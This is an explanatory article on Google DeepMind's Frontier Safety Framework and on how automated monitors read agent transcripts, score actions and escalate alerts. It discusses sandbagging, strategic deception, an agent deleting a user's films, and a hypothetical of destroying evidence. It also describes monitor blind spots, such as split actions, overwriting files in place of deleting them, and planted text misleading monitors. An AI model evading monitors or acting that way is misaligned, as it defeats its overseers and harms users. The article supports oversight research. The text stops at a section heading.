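# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Automated Monitoring of AI Agents

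## What the framework is and what an automated monitor does

The Frontier Safety Framework is the set of rules Google uses to find severe dangers in its most advanced AI models and to decide what safeguards those models need. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first edition in 2024. One of the safeguards is monitoring, in which a second AI system reads a model's written reasoning and its actions, flags whatever looks unsafe, and passes it to a person. Monitoring matters more now that many models work as agents, meaning they can use tools to run code, edit files or send messages.

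Google DeepMind began in 2010 as an independent London company, and Google bought it in 2014. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's assistant app. These models also write advertising copy and answer questions in Google Search (Rijo, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, 2026). In August 2026, Google gathered its AI leaders in California, and Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to a strategic chairman's role (The Straits Times, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice president (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026).

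### What the framework covers

The current edition, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is twenty pages long. "Frontier" refers to models whose general abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. The framework covers only risks that Google ranks as severe or, since April 2026, as significant. Other risks fall under the company's broader AI Principles. In outline, Google identifies the abilities that would let a model cause such harm if nothing prevented it, tests models for those abilities, and prepares safeguards for any model that has them.

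Google sorts the dangers into two groups. The first is misuse, where a hostile person or organisation uses a model's abilities to do harm, whether through the public product or through a stolen copy. Misuse has three domains:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** a model helps someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack of this kind.
- **Cyber:** a model helps with an attack on computer systems.
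- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a highly persuasive model to change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. Google labels its work on this domain exploratory.

The other group combines machine learning research with misalignment, the case where a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. Google includes research because a model able to do AI research could speed up progress until society is less able to manage the risks. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) connect this to misalignment because a developer would probably use such a model to build and deploy other AI systems. A model with the wrong aims could do the most damage in that role.

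Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, when Rijo wrote about it.

Google DeepMind added misalignment to the framework in stages. The original domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's archive entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, roughly the risk that a model might appear to share its developers' aims while working against them. In version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues added harmful manipulation and extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Misalignment was labelled exploratory until version 3.1, which combined it with machine learning research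 in a single domain.

Other developers have similar documents. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies. Google's was then at version 3.0. Google concedes in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

Another limit is that Google's own governance bodies decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, although Google promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited. That criticism gained some weight in August 2026. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a responsibility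 team of about 90 people out of DeepMind into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy, and people inside the company worried about the team's independence.

### Why an agent's mistakes matter more

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent carries out the step itself. If a chatbot suggests a command that would erase the wrong folder, nothing is erased unless the user copies and runs it, and the user may notice the mistake first. An agent with access to the same computer runs the command, reads the result and goes on to the next step, which may build on the error.

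The harm an agent can do therefore depends on what it can access. An agent that can send mail, change a company's code or delete its data can do much more damage than one that can only read a calendar, and some of those actions are irreversible.

Google is moving its products towards AI agents. *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes the app's change from a chatbot into a personal assistant that takes actions for its user. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented that model as built for real-world coding, knowledge work in companies and cyber defence, where a model is more useful if it can act. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) expected agentic abilities to let future systems plan and carry out actions autonomously.

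The framework uses the term "high-risk internal deployments" for cases where Google's employees use a model for purposes that could lead to severe harm. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. An agent's error in this work could weaken the systems that protect other models or carry over into future models.

### One deletion, three possible causes

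For example, a user whose laptop is nearly full might tell an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the largest folders and finds forty gigabytes of video in one named "exports". It writes that the files look like leftovers from an editing program and deletes them, but they were the user's only copies of her family films.

The transcript records the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software) and their results. In this example, it contains the user's request, the list of folders, the remark about leftovers, the delete command and the computer's confirmation. The remark is part of the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

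The most likely explanation is a mistake or overeagerness. The agent was trying to do what the user wanted and misjudged the folder, or it took a request for "some" space as permission to clear as much as it could.

Hostile instructions from outside could lead to the same deletion. For example, the agent might look up advice on cleaning a disk and read a web page where someone had planted a line telling AI agents to delete video folders. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It is possible because an agent receives both its user's orders and the material it is working on as text, and can mistake one for the other.

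The remaining possibility is misalignment, which is far-fetched if the folder held only family films. It would be misalignment if the folder also held screen recordings of an earlier job in which the agent had skipped its checks, and the agent deleted the folder to get rid of them, using the user's request as a cover.

The line between overeagerness and misalignment is blurry. One bad guess about a folder is a mistake, but a model that regularly oversteps its instructions to finish a task is acting in ways its developers did not intend, which is what misalignment means. Google appears to agree, since the alignment assessment in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers overreach as well as cheating.

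There is some evidence from Google's own agents about which cause is most common. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) report that most of the events flagged in a study of a million coding tasks did not come from adversarial intent, and that many came from an agent misreading its task or being too eager to complete it. This fits ordinary experience with software, but Google was classifying its own cases, and doing so required inferring causes from transcripts.

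That inference is harder than seeing the act itself. Whatever the reason for the deletion, the transcript contains the same command and folder name, and a reader can compare them with the request. The user asked for space and didn't mention videos, and the agent deleted the folder without asking her or making a backup. That is reason enough to raise an alarm, although even this takes judgement, because the same command would have been good work if the folder had really held an editing program's leftover files.

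Identifying the cause of an act takes more evidence than identifying the act. A planted instruction has to enter through something the agent read, so it usually leaves a trace, and a reader with the full transcript has a fair chance of finding it. An honest mistake and a concealed motive, however, may look the same in the transcript. A model that had misjudged the folder would write "These look like leftovers", but so might a model with something to hide. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to look beyond the one transcript, for instance by giving the model similar folders many times and checking whether it deletes the ones that contain evidence against it more often than the rest.

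The cause doesn't matter for stopping the deletion, but it does affect what happens next. After a mistake, the user restores her files if she can and gives the agent narrower permissions. After a prompt injection, someone needs to find the planted text before other agents read it. If the cause was misalignment, the fault is in the model, so every other copy of it is suspect, whatever its task.

### Who reads the transcript

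An automated monitor is an AI system or program that reads an agent's transcript and flags actions that look unsafe. A simple one might be a rule that raises an alert whenever an agent deletes anything outside a temporary folder. This rule would catch the deletion of the films, but it would also flag many deletions that users wanted. A monitor that is itself an AI model can consider the command in light of the user's request and the steps that led up to it, but it can also make mistakes.

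In an arrangement called a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it, or reviews it after a monitor has flagged it. If the agent has to ask before deleting the films, their owner sees the folder's name and says no. If a reviewer opens an alert an hour later, the films are already gone, and the review helps her only if a backup exists or if it prevents the next such deletion. But asking about every step would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

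### Watching the user and watching the agent

Google uses the word "monitoring" for two different safeguards, so it is easy to misread a statement about one as being about the other.

Google guards against misuse by monitoring the people who use its models. The framework lists this monitoring alongside account moderation, user verification and the detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse to do. If Google confirms that a customer is misusing a model, it can restrict the customer's account.

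To guard against misalignment, Google monitors the model. The suspect is now the agent, and the user may well be its victim. The framework pairs this monitoring with escalation, in which someone passes a worrying case upward for a decision, and lists it with limits on what the model can reach, auditing, and training meant to give the model the right aims. The contents of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon make the same separation, giving monitoring tied to account enforcement its own section and placing monitoring of the model under "AI Control", the practice of securing a system on the assumption that its model might be misaligned.

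The two safeguards also apply to different deployments. The framework's misuse process covers models that Google releases to outsiders. Google currently considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. The process for machine learning research and misalignment also covers high-risk internal deployments, because a misaligned agent could do harm without being released. "Automated monitor" here means a system that watches the agent. It does not include "post-market monitoring", Google's term for gathering information about incidents and risks once a model is in use.

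Neither safeguard can replace the other. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network because a user told it to, it has followed its instructions, and the user is the person to stop. In the disk-space case, a monitor looking for malicious users would find nothing because the request was innocent. Only reading the agent's own steps would reveal the deletion. Prompt injection does involve a malicious person, but that person does not hold the account, and closing it would punish the woman who lost her films.

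## When the framework calls for monitoring

Version 3.1 of the framework requires Google to monitor a model's written reasoning only after Google concludes that the model may be able to get around basic oversight, that using it inside the company would currently be too risky, and that monitoring is the safeguard to add. Google makes all three judgements itself. The work behind them starts before there is a model to test, when Google asks how an AI system could do severe harm.

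### From threats to capability levels

Google uses threat modelling to identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the abilities it would need to do so. The minimum set of abilities needed becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds at which significant but not severe harm becomes possible. Google has set TCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for machine learning research and misalignment, but not yet for cyber attacks or manipulation.

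The evidence behind the CCLs varies a lot. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff examined more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous fifteen years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. For AI research they had no historical data, so they set the CCLs by overall judgement and did not try to calculate the harm.

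For misalignment, Google DeepMind settled on three ways a model might do severe harm: sabotaging code, research or decisions. It argues that a model would need two abilities for any of them. One is stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, which its researchers say would have to be at the 95th percentile of human ability. The other is situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting the model runs in, which would only have to be basic. If the argument holds, a model that lacks either ability cannot do severe harm in these ways, whatever its aims. This is useful because a model's abilities are easier to test than its aims.

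However, this argument holds only if someone checks the agent's work. An agent with bad aims could sabotage code that nobody reviews, even without stealth. The argument also doesn't cover accidents. The agent that deleted the family films needed neither ability, and similar mistakes made up many of the flagged events in Google's coding study. The levels that can trigger monitoring for misalignment therefore concern a rarer danger than the problems monitors mostly catch.

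### Testing a model against the levels

Google tests a new frontier model against the levels before first releasing it outside the company, in what it calls a critical capability assessment. It may skip the assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the risk. Later versions of the same model need a new assessment only if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better, and if Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff check new versions for such changes after post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of data.

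The external release is the only fixed point in this schedule. In AGORA's copy of version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method) and after every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) promised only to test its most powerful models "regularly".

Version 3.1 sets no deadline for Google to find out whether a model already in use inside the company, including as an agent, has reached a misalignment or research level. Google says its process runs throughout development, and a model that has reached one of these levels cannot enter high-risk internal use without approval.

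The main tests in the assessment are early warning evaluations, which estimate how close a model is to a CCL or TCL. A bare model often does worse than an agent built around it, so Google tries to test with suitable supporting software and enough computing time.

For each CCL, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the level. A model that crosses this threshold may not have reached the CCL, but a successor might before the next assessment. Google then examines the model more closely, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

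Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google DeepMind counted both as successes after experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly. The score put the model over the alert threshold, but it finished none of the 13 challenges in a newer set, each of which simulated a complete attack. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the CCL and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

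When the evidence is inconclusive, Google DeepMind designates a model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards as though it had reached that level. It initially gave this designation to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but further analysis put the model below the level. Version 3.0 then redefined the level to track real-world harm more closely, and under the new definition Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. There are good reasons for such a change, since a model can know a lot of biology without making an attack more likely. Still, the result of an assessment depends on how Google defines the level as well as on the model.

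TCLs have no alert thresholds. Staff still estimate how close a model is to a TCL, but the framework requires no action when a model gets close. For misalignment, the first required action therefore comes when a model reaches the TCL.

### How the wording on misalignment changed

Google has rewritten its provisions on misalignment in every edition, and the role of monitoring has changed each time.

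| Version | Level for misalignment | Role of automated monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | An example of protection against improper access by staff |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2, both CCLs | "An effective mitigation" at Level 1 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same two levels, "illustrative only" | "One possible mitigation" at Level 1 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | An example of a safeguard to add if internal use is too risky without it |

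Version 1.0 lists "Misaligned AI" only as a possible addition, with a note that systems acting adversarially against people might call for new evaluations and controls. AGORA's copy includes a level for autonomy, which a model would reach by acquiring resources and running copies of itself on rented hardware, but Google treated this as a misuse risk. The automated monitoring in this version was also meant to stop people inside the company from misusing a dangerous ability.

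Version 2.0 introduced levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reached Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reached Level 2 if that concern remained even when a monitor read its outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind believed that an automated monitor on the model's explicit reasoning was effective at Level 1. It did not yet have a mitigation for Level 2, but was researching them.

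Under the same edition, a developer could justify deploying a model by claiming either that it was too weak to undermine human control substantially or that a monitor that had passed an adversarial test would catch it if it tried. Once neither claim held, the model had reached Level 2. No other version defines the role of monitoring so clearly. Even so, the commitment was not firm, because elsewhere in the document Google DeepMind wrote only that automated monitoring "may be applied" at Level 1.

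In version 3.0, Google kept both definitions but committed to less when a model met them. It now said it might use monitoring in high-stakes internal deployments. It removed the passage about the two claims and gave no rule for deciding whether a model at either level was safe enough to deploy.

By definition, a model reaches these levels when it is able to evade oversight, whether or not it ever tries. Google's announcement of this edition also blurred that distinction by describing the levels as marking when a model "starts to think deceptively" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

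Version 3.0 was stricter about models at the research CCLs. It required a review before large-scale internal deployments as well as external ones, because Google now recognised that a model good at AI research might also be better at undermining human control. It listed "monitoring and escalation" among the possible safeguards. The binding requirements on misalignment thus depended on a model's research ability, while the levels for stealth were only illustrations. The Gemini 3 Pro report defends this choice by calling the research levels the more mature approach.

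The stealth level became binding in version 3.1. Its definition repeats that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word, but Google dropped the exploratory label and attached consequences. Google also moved the level from the critical to the tracked category, so the harm now counts as significant rather than severe. Google explains that misalignment risks may begin at this level and may become severe at the research CCLs.

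Version 3.1 has no replacement for Level 2. When Google assesses its safeguards under this version, it may still consider how likely a model is to circumvent, disable or subvert them. But there is no longer a published threshold at which Google would have to admit that reading a model's outputs is not enough. This is a loss for outsiders, because a model could cross that threshold without Google having to report it as a level reached. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 was also the only edition that Google published without a press release.

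### What version 3.1 commits Google to

Once a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment to judge how much risk remains with safeguards in place. Google may consider the model's inclinations, its abilities and the defences around it, and must consider high-risk uses inside the company. The framework sets no interval for these assessments.

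If Google assesses the risk from internal deployment and judges it unacceptable without more safeguards, it will add safeguards such as "chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments". Google therefore firmly commits only to assessing the risk and reducing it if it is too high. It could do both without monitoring the agent's reasoning, for example by taking away some of the agent's tools.

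Suppose a new Gemini model has reached the TCL, and a team at Google wants it to maintain the software that controls access to the company's servers. That software is security infrastructure, so this counts as a high-risk internal deployment, and the team cannot start until the responsible governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. If that finding depends on a monitor reading the agent's reasoning, Google has to run the monitor, but if the body accepts the risk because the agent can only propose changes and engineers check each one, the framework requires no monitor.

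Google can also accept the risk if it considers the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make misalignment dangerous. That judgement is harder to justify at this TCL. A model reaches it because it may be able to get around basic oversight, and such a model is harder to judge by its good behaviour. Google would need evidence that held even if the model knew it was being tested.

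The rules are less specific for agents that Google offers to outsiders. External deployments of a model at the TCL also need approval, and the safeguards that Google may develop for them include monitoring and escalation. However, the passage on chain-of-thought monitoring is about the risk from internal deployment. Google aims to tell governments about a model only when it has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, so a model that has reached only the TCL would not qualify.

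The framework's levels set a minimum for monitoring, and Google can do more. The framework states that its safeguards are not exclusive to models that might pose a severe risk, so a monitor on a Gemini agent would not by itself show that the model had reached one of the levels.

### The two levels for AI research

Above the stealth level, version 3.1 has two CCLs for machine learning research:

- **Acceleration level 1:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.
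- **Automation level 1:** the model could take over all the work of any Google research team that is trying to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost.

In version 1.0, the lower research level was a model that could significantly speed up work at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The framework has included no figure since version 3.0, which leaves Google more room to decide what counts as "substantially".

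Another small change made the acceleration level harder to reach. In version 2.0 a model qualified if it "can or has been used" to accelerate development, and version 3.0 dropped the "can". A model now reaches the level only once the acceleration has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google can use its own progress as evidence for that warning, along with test scores, because it says it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

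For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind relied mainly on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that each take a person several hours. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that needed internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. The model roughly doubled its predecessors' scores on two tasks, but its overall score stayed substantially below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a small part of what researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

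That inference is plausible for an agent working alone, but weaker for a company in which thousands of people use models every day. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into people's work than from a model by itself, and a benchmark of isolated tasks might not detect that kind of acceleration.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a holistic assessment of research risks, made in addition to testing the model against the levels. The assessment found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On those findings, AI research at Google had not yet met the description of either CCL, though one would expect progress towards them to begin with the automation of components.

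If a model does reach one of these levels, Google has to back its residual risk assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the stated use. Google also recommends much stronger protection against theft of the model, which would also make it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company. As at the TCL, monitoring is on the list of safeguards that Google "may include". The framework does not make a monitor mandatory in itself at any level.

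### Which internal uses count as high-risk

Much depends on which internal deployments Google treats as high-risk. Google's glossary defines a use as high-risk if it has "the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", as automating AI research might.

In version 3.0 the corresponding rule applied to "large scale" internal deployments. The new wording suits agents better, because the harm they can do depends more on their access than on their number, but scale was easier to check. Google now has to decide whether a given use could enable a severe threat, and the framework doesn't specify who makes that decision or how.

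Many cases will be hard to classify. An agent that writes an entire training experiment is clearly helping to automate research. It is less clear whether an agent that fixes bugs in researchers' software is also doing so, although a subtle fault in that software could affect every experiment that runs on it.

This definition also does not match the TCL, which is meant to catch significant harm that falls short of severe. An internal use counts as high-risk only if it could enable a severe threat. Read literally, the rules would let Google use a model at the TCL internally in ways that could cause significant harm, without requiring prior approval. Google may well apply "high-risk" more broadly in practice. The periodic assessments might also cover such uses, since the text requires them to include high-risk deployments but does not limit them to those.

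New permissions create a similar difficulty. An existing model gets a fresh assessment when its own abilities increase, but giving an unchanged model access to more systems lets the agent do more harm without making the model more capable. If the model is already at the TCL, the new access might turn an ordinary use into a high-risk one that requires approval, but nothing in the misalignment process would require reassessing a model below the TCL. Google's early warning evaluations are supposed to anticipate the kinds of systems people will build around a model, which helps only to the extent that the testers guess correctly.

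### How Gemini models have scored

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It concluded that the model lacked the necessary abilities in both areas and had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Level 2 is higher, so the model had not reached that either. Since the TCL adopted Level 1's definition, Gemini 3 Pro would presumably have fallen short of the TCL as well.

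Each challenge tests a different skill that an agent might need to undermine its overseers, so a score of 1 in 4 does not mean that the model would evade oversight a quarter of the time. Google DeepMind argues that a model lacking most of these skills could not carry out serious sabotage from beginning to end.

Despite general progress, Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well on these tests as the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two situational awareness challenges and a much lower score on one of the stealth challenges. The staff tested a similar, earlier version of the model, with added software to help it plan and reflect, and based the results on 50 attempts. The drop is a reason for some caution, because a low score can mean either that a newer model has lost an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

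A model could also do badly on these tests on purpose. The more situational awareness it has, the more likely it is to notice that it is being tested. Low scores cannot rule this out, because a model that was deliberately underperforming would produce them too. Nothing in Gemini 3 Pro's results suggests that it did this, and its low scores are consistent with those of its predecessors. The problem will grow as models improve. Google DeepMind discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of its Gemini 4 Argon report.

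For Argon, Google DeepMind placed the CCL and TCL assessments in a chapter on loss of control. It supplemented them with a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks and a separate assessment of the model's alignment. This is sensible because a count of solved challenges can support the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but it gives little guidance once a model starts to pass.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's own experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour when the model worked as an agent, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. If a model passed tests of those abilities, the same finding would be much more serious, and Google would need either strong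 evidence about the model's aims or safeguards, such as a monitor, that could detect deception as it happened.

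## How a monitor reads an agent's work and raises an alert

Google lists monitoring as one of four kinds of safeguard against misalignment, but its framework does not explain how a monitor works. A footnote refers readers to a chapter of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues that covers these measures in more detail. The paper is a research agenda, so it describes what Google DeepMind thinks a developer should build, and much of this was still an open problem when the paper was published.

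All four safeguards could have helped the user who lost her family films. Alignment training might have made the agent more likely to ask before deleting them. Tighter permissions could have limited it to temporary files. A monitor could have flagged the deletion, and an audit could then have checked whether something was wrong with the model. Shah and colleagues treat training as the first line of defence and the other three as a second, which should limit the damage if training has failed. They consider monitoring particularly important because it should improve as AI does.

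Permissions are the simplest of these measures, and they can be stricter for an agent than for an employee. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might have read-only access to the internet, plus a short list of sites where it can change things. This would be impractical for a human engineer, who has too many different duties. But an agent that is supposed to free disk space has to be able to delete files, so a monitor is needed to check whether it is deleting the right ones.

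### What the monitor receives

The developer decides how much of the transcript the monitor gets. If it gets only the delete command, it can tell that forty gigabytes are about to be deleted, but not whether the user wanted that. If it also gets her request, it can compare the command with what she asked for. With the earlier steps, it can also check whether the agent looked at any of the videos before calling them leftovers. The agent's written reasoning adds an explanation for the deletion, which may not be the real one.

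According to *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), a common approach is to give an AI model either the whole transcript or a slice of it. Reading a slice takes less compute, but the slice can leave out what makes an action harmful. Suppose the agent moves the films to the recycle bin at step 12 and empties the bin at step 31. A monitor that reads only the last few steps would see an agent emptying a recycle bin to free disk space, which is what one would expect it to do.

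Giving the monitor the full transcript also has drawbacks. Long transcripts take more compute to process and may contain private material. They also include text from outside sources, such as web pages, and an instruction planted in that text could mislead the monitor as well as the agent.

### What the monitor is asked

A monitor that is itself an AI model needs instructions about what to look for. If the developer asks it whether the agent seems malicious, it will probably not flag the deletion of the films, because nothing in the transcript looks hostile. It should flag the deletion if asked whether the agent did something that the user had not authorised and could not easily undo, and this question works whatever caused the agent to do it.

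AI judges make errors and sometimes invent things. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* describes one remedy, a rubric, which is a list of set criteria that the judge scores one by one. For the disk-space task, the judge might score whether the agent deleted anything the user hadn't mentioned, whether it checked the contents first, and whether a backup existed. These questions are easier to answer than a general question about safety, and the answers are easier for a person to check afterwards.

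The paper's own system detects problems with fixed algorithms rather than an AI judge. It turns the transcript into a graph of the agent's actions and a sequence of problem-solving phases, which the algorithms search for signs that the agent has gone off course. A separate component advises the agent on how to correct itself. The argument for this design is that an AI judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript, so adding one to an already unpredictable agent makes the whole system less stable.

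That helps with problems that show up in the pattern of an agent's work, such as repeating the same steps. It would probably not help with the films, because a good clean-up can also involve listing the large folders and deleting one of them. Recognizing the mistake depends on what the folder contained and what the user meant by her request, and a monitor has to understand language to judge that.

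### From a score to an alert

Suppose the monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the developer has set the alert threshold at 70. Before deleting the films, the agent cleared the browser's cache, which holds temporary copies of web pages. The monitor gives that step a 6. It gives the deletion an 82, with a short explanation that the user did not mention videos and the agent did not ask her or make a backup. Since 82 is above the threshold, the system raises an alert.

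A threshold of 90 would have produced no alert, while a threshold of 5 would also have produced alerts for clearing the cache and many other harmless actions. In setting the threshold, the developer balances missed cases against false alarms, and the right balance depends partly on how much harm a missed case could do.

A score of 82 means an 82 per cent chance that the action was unsafe only if the monitor is well calibrated, so that about 82 in every hundred actions with this score turn out to be unsafe. Shah and colleagues want monitors to have calibrated uncertainty because a monitor has to recognise when a case is too hard for it. But language models are unreliable at reporting how sure they are. Shah and colleagues discuss remedies such as teaching a model to put its uncertainty into words, checking whether its answers stay consistent when the input changes slightly, and reading signs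 of uncertainty from its internal activity. If a trivial rewording changed the deletion's score from 82 to 35, the case should go to a better judge, whichever score came first.

Some monitors assign a severity level, including one that OpenAI uses for its own staff's coding agents. It covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months, IT Brief Australia reports. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Members of the safety and security teams reviewed about 1,000 conversations that triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. Severity levels are useful because a small chance of a disaster and a large chance of a nuisance may deserve different responses, even if a single score would rank them together.

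### Passing a case upward

Having the best available model read everything would be expensive, so Shah and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a cheap monitor reads all the activity and passes anything suspicious or unclear to a more capable one. The cheap monitor should miss very little, even if that means many false alarms. Each later stage should be more precise, with people reviewing only the cases that remain.

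Screening tasks with a cheap monitor first can save a lot of money. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and a cheap monitor costs one unit per task while a strong one costs 50. Using the strong monitor for everything costs 500,000 units a day. If the cheap monitor reads everything and passes on 5 per cent, the first stage costs 10,000 units and the second 25,000, for a total of 7 per cent of the original cost. If the strong monitor then flags one in 25 of the 500 tasks it receives, people have 20 alerts a day to read.

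In the disk-space case, the first stage could be a rule that flags any deletion outside a temporary folder. A small model might then compare the command with the user's request and label the case unclear. A larger model would read the full transcript, give it the score of 82 and send it to a reviewer.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the later stages never check what the first stage lets through. If the rule covers only the delete command and the agent destroys the films by saving other files over them, the larger model never reviews the action. The first stage therefore needs to err on the side of flagging too much. Shah and colleagues also want the system to devote little effort to actions that could do no great harm and more to those that are both consequential and hard to interpret. They compare the problem to detecting cyber attacks, where nearly all the logs record harmless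 behaviour.

A monitor will often be a weaker model than the agent it watches, to keep costs down. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, once developers have aligned it, to oversee the next. Because the monitor might itself be misaligned and deliberately not report what it finds, they mainly suggest testing it with made-up cases of bad behaviour that it cannot tell from real ones.

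### Checking afterwards

Monitoring is least disruptive when the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has finished, because the agent doesn't have to wait. The monitor can take as long as it needs, and it has the most evidence because the transcript includes the result of every command. Shah and Flynn's study of a million coding tasks used an internal prototype that worked this way. Most of the flags in the study did not involve hostile intent.

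An alert that arrives an hour after the deletion is too late to save the films, even if the monitor's assessment is correct. It may still help the user if she has a backup, and it may lead the developer to fix the agent before it deletes someone else's files.

The people using agents may not notice such things as they happen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely watched their agents work, and that most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning. The paper suggests this was because they gave their agents small, mostly simple tasks, so a quick glance or a check of the finished work seemed enough. That is sensible for a small piece of code, which the developer can read before using it. It works less well for the disk, where checking the finished work would show only the forty gigabytes of free space the user had asked for.

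### Checking before the action

To prevent the deletion, the monitor has to read the command before the computer runs it. The system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* checks after the agent has decided on its next step but before it takes it. The monitor has less information then than it would after the command runs, because it has to predict the result from the command alone.

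It also makes the agent slower. If a task has 40 steps and each check takes three seconds, the checks add two minutes. Much of that delay is avoidable, since many steps only read something. If the agent changes anything in just five of the 40 steps, checking only those five adds 15 seconds. False alarms are harder to get around, because they now interrupt good work, whereas a false alarm after the fact only takes up some of a reviewer's time. And if the monitor breaks down, the developer has to choose between stopping every agent that depends on it and letting them run unchecked.

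According to IT Brief Australia, faster checks could eventually let OpenAI's monitor examine actions before OpenAI's agents take them. Speed depends partly on how much computation the monitor needs, because a strong monitor that runs at every step rereads much of the same transcript each time unless the developer finds a way to reuse the monitor's earlier work.

Some systems try to avoid the delay by checking while the agent carries on. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes one called Wink, in which a language model inspects the transcript at fixed intervals. The paper's objection is that a severe error may become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes. A computer can delete a folder in a second, while a language model may need ten seconds to read the transcript. The fixed interval is also a problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. If inspections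 come every ten steps and the agent deletes the films just after one of them, it can do more damage in the nine steps before the next.

*Cadence* contrasts this with LivePlan, which can block an action. LivePlan compares an agent's actions with the expected phases of a job. If the agent skips a phase without permission or gets stuck in a loop, LivePlan stops the proposed action and has a language model write guidance, which the agent uses to produce a new action.

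### Why it matters whether an action can be undone

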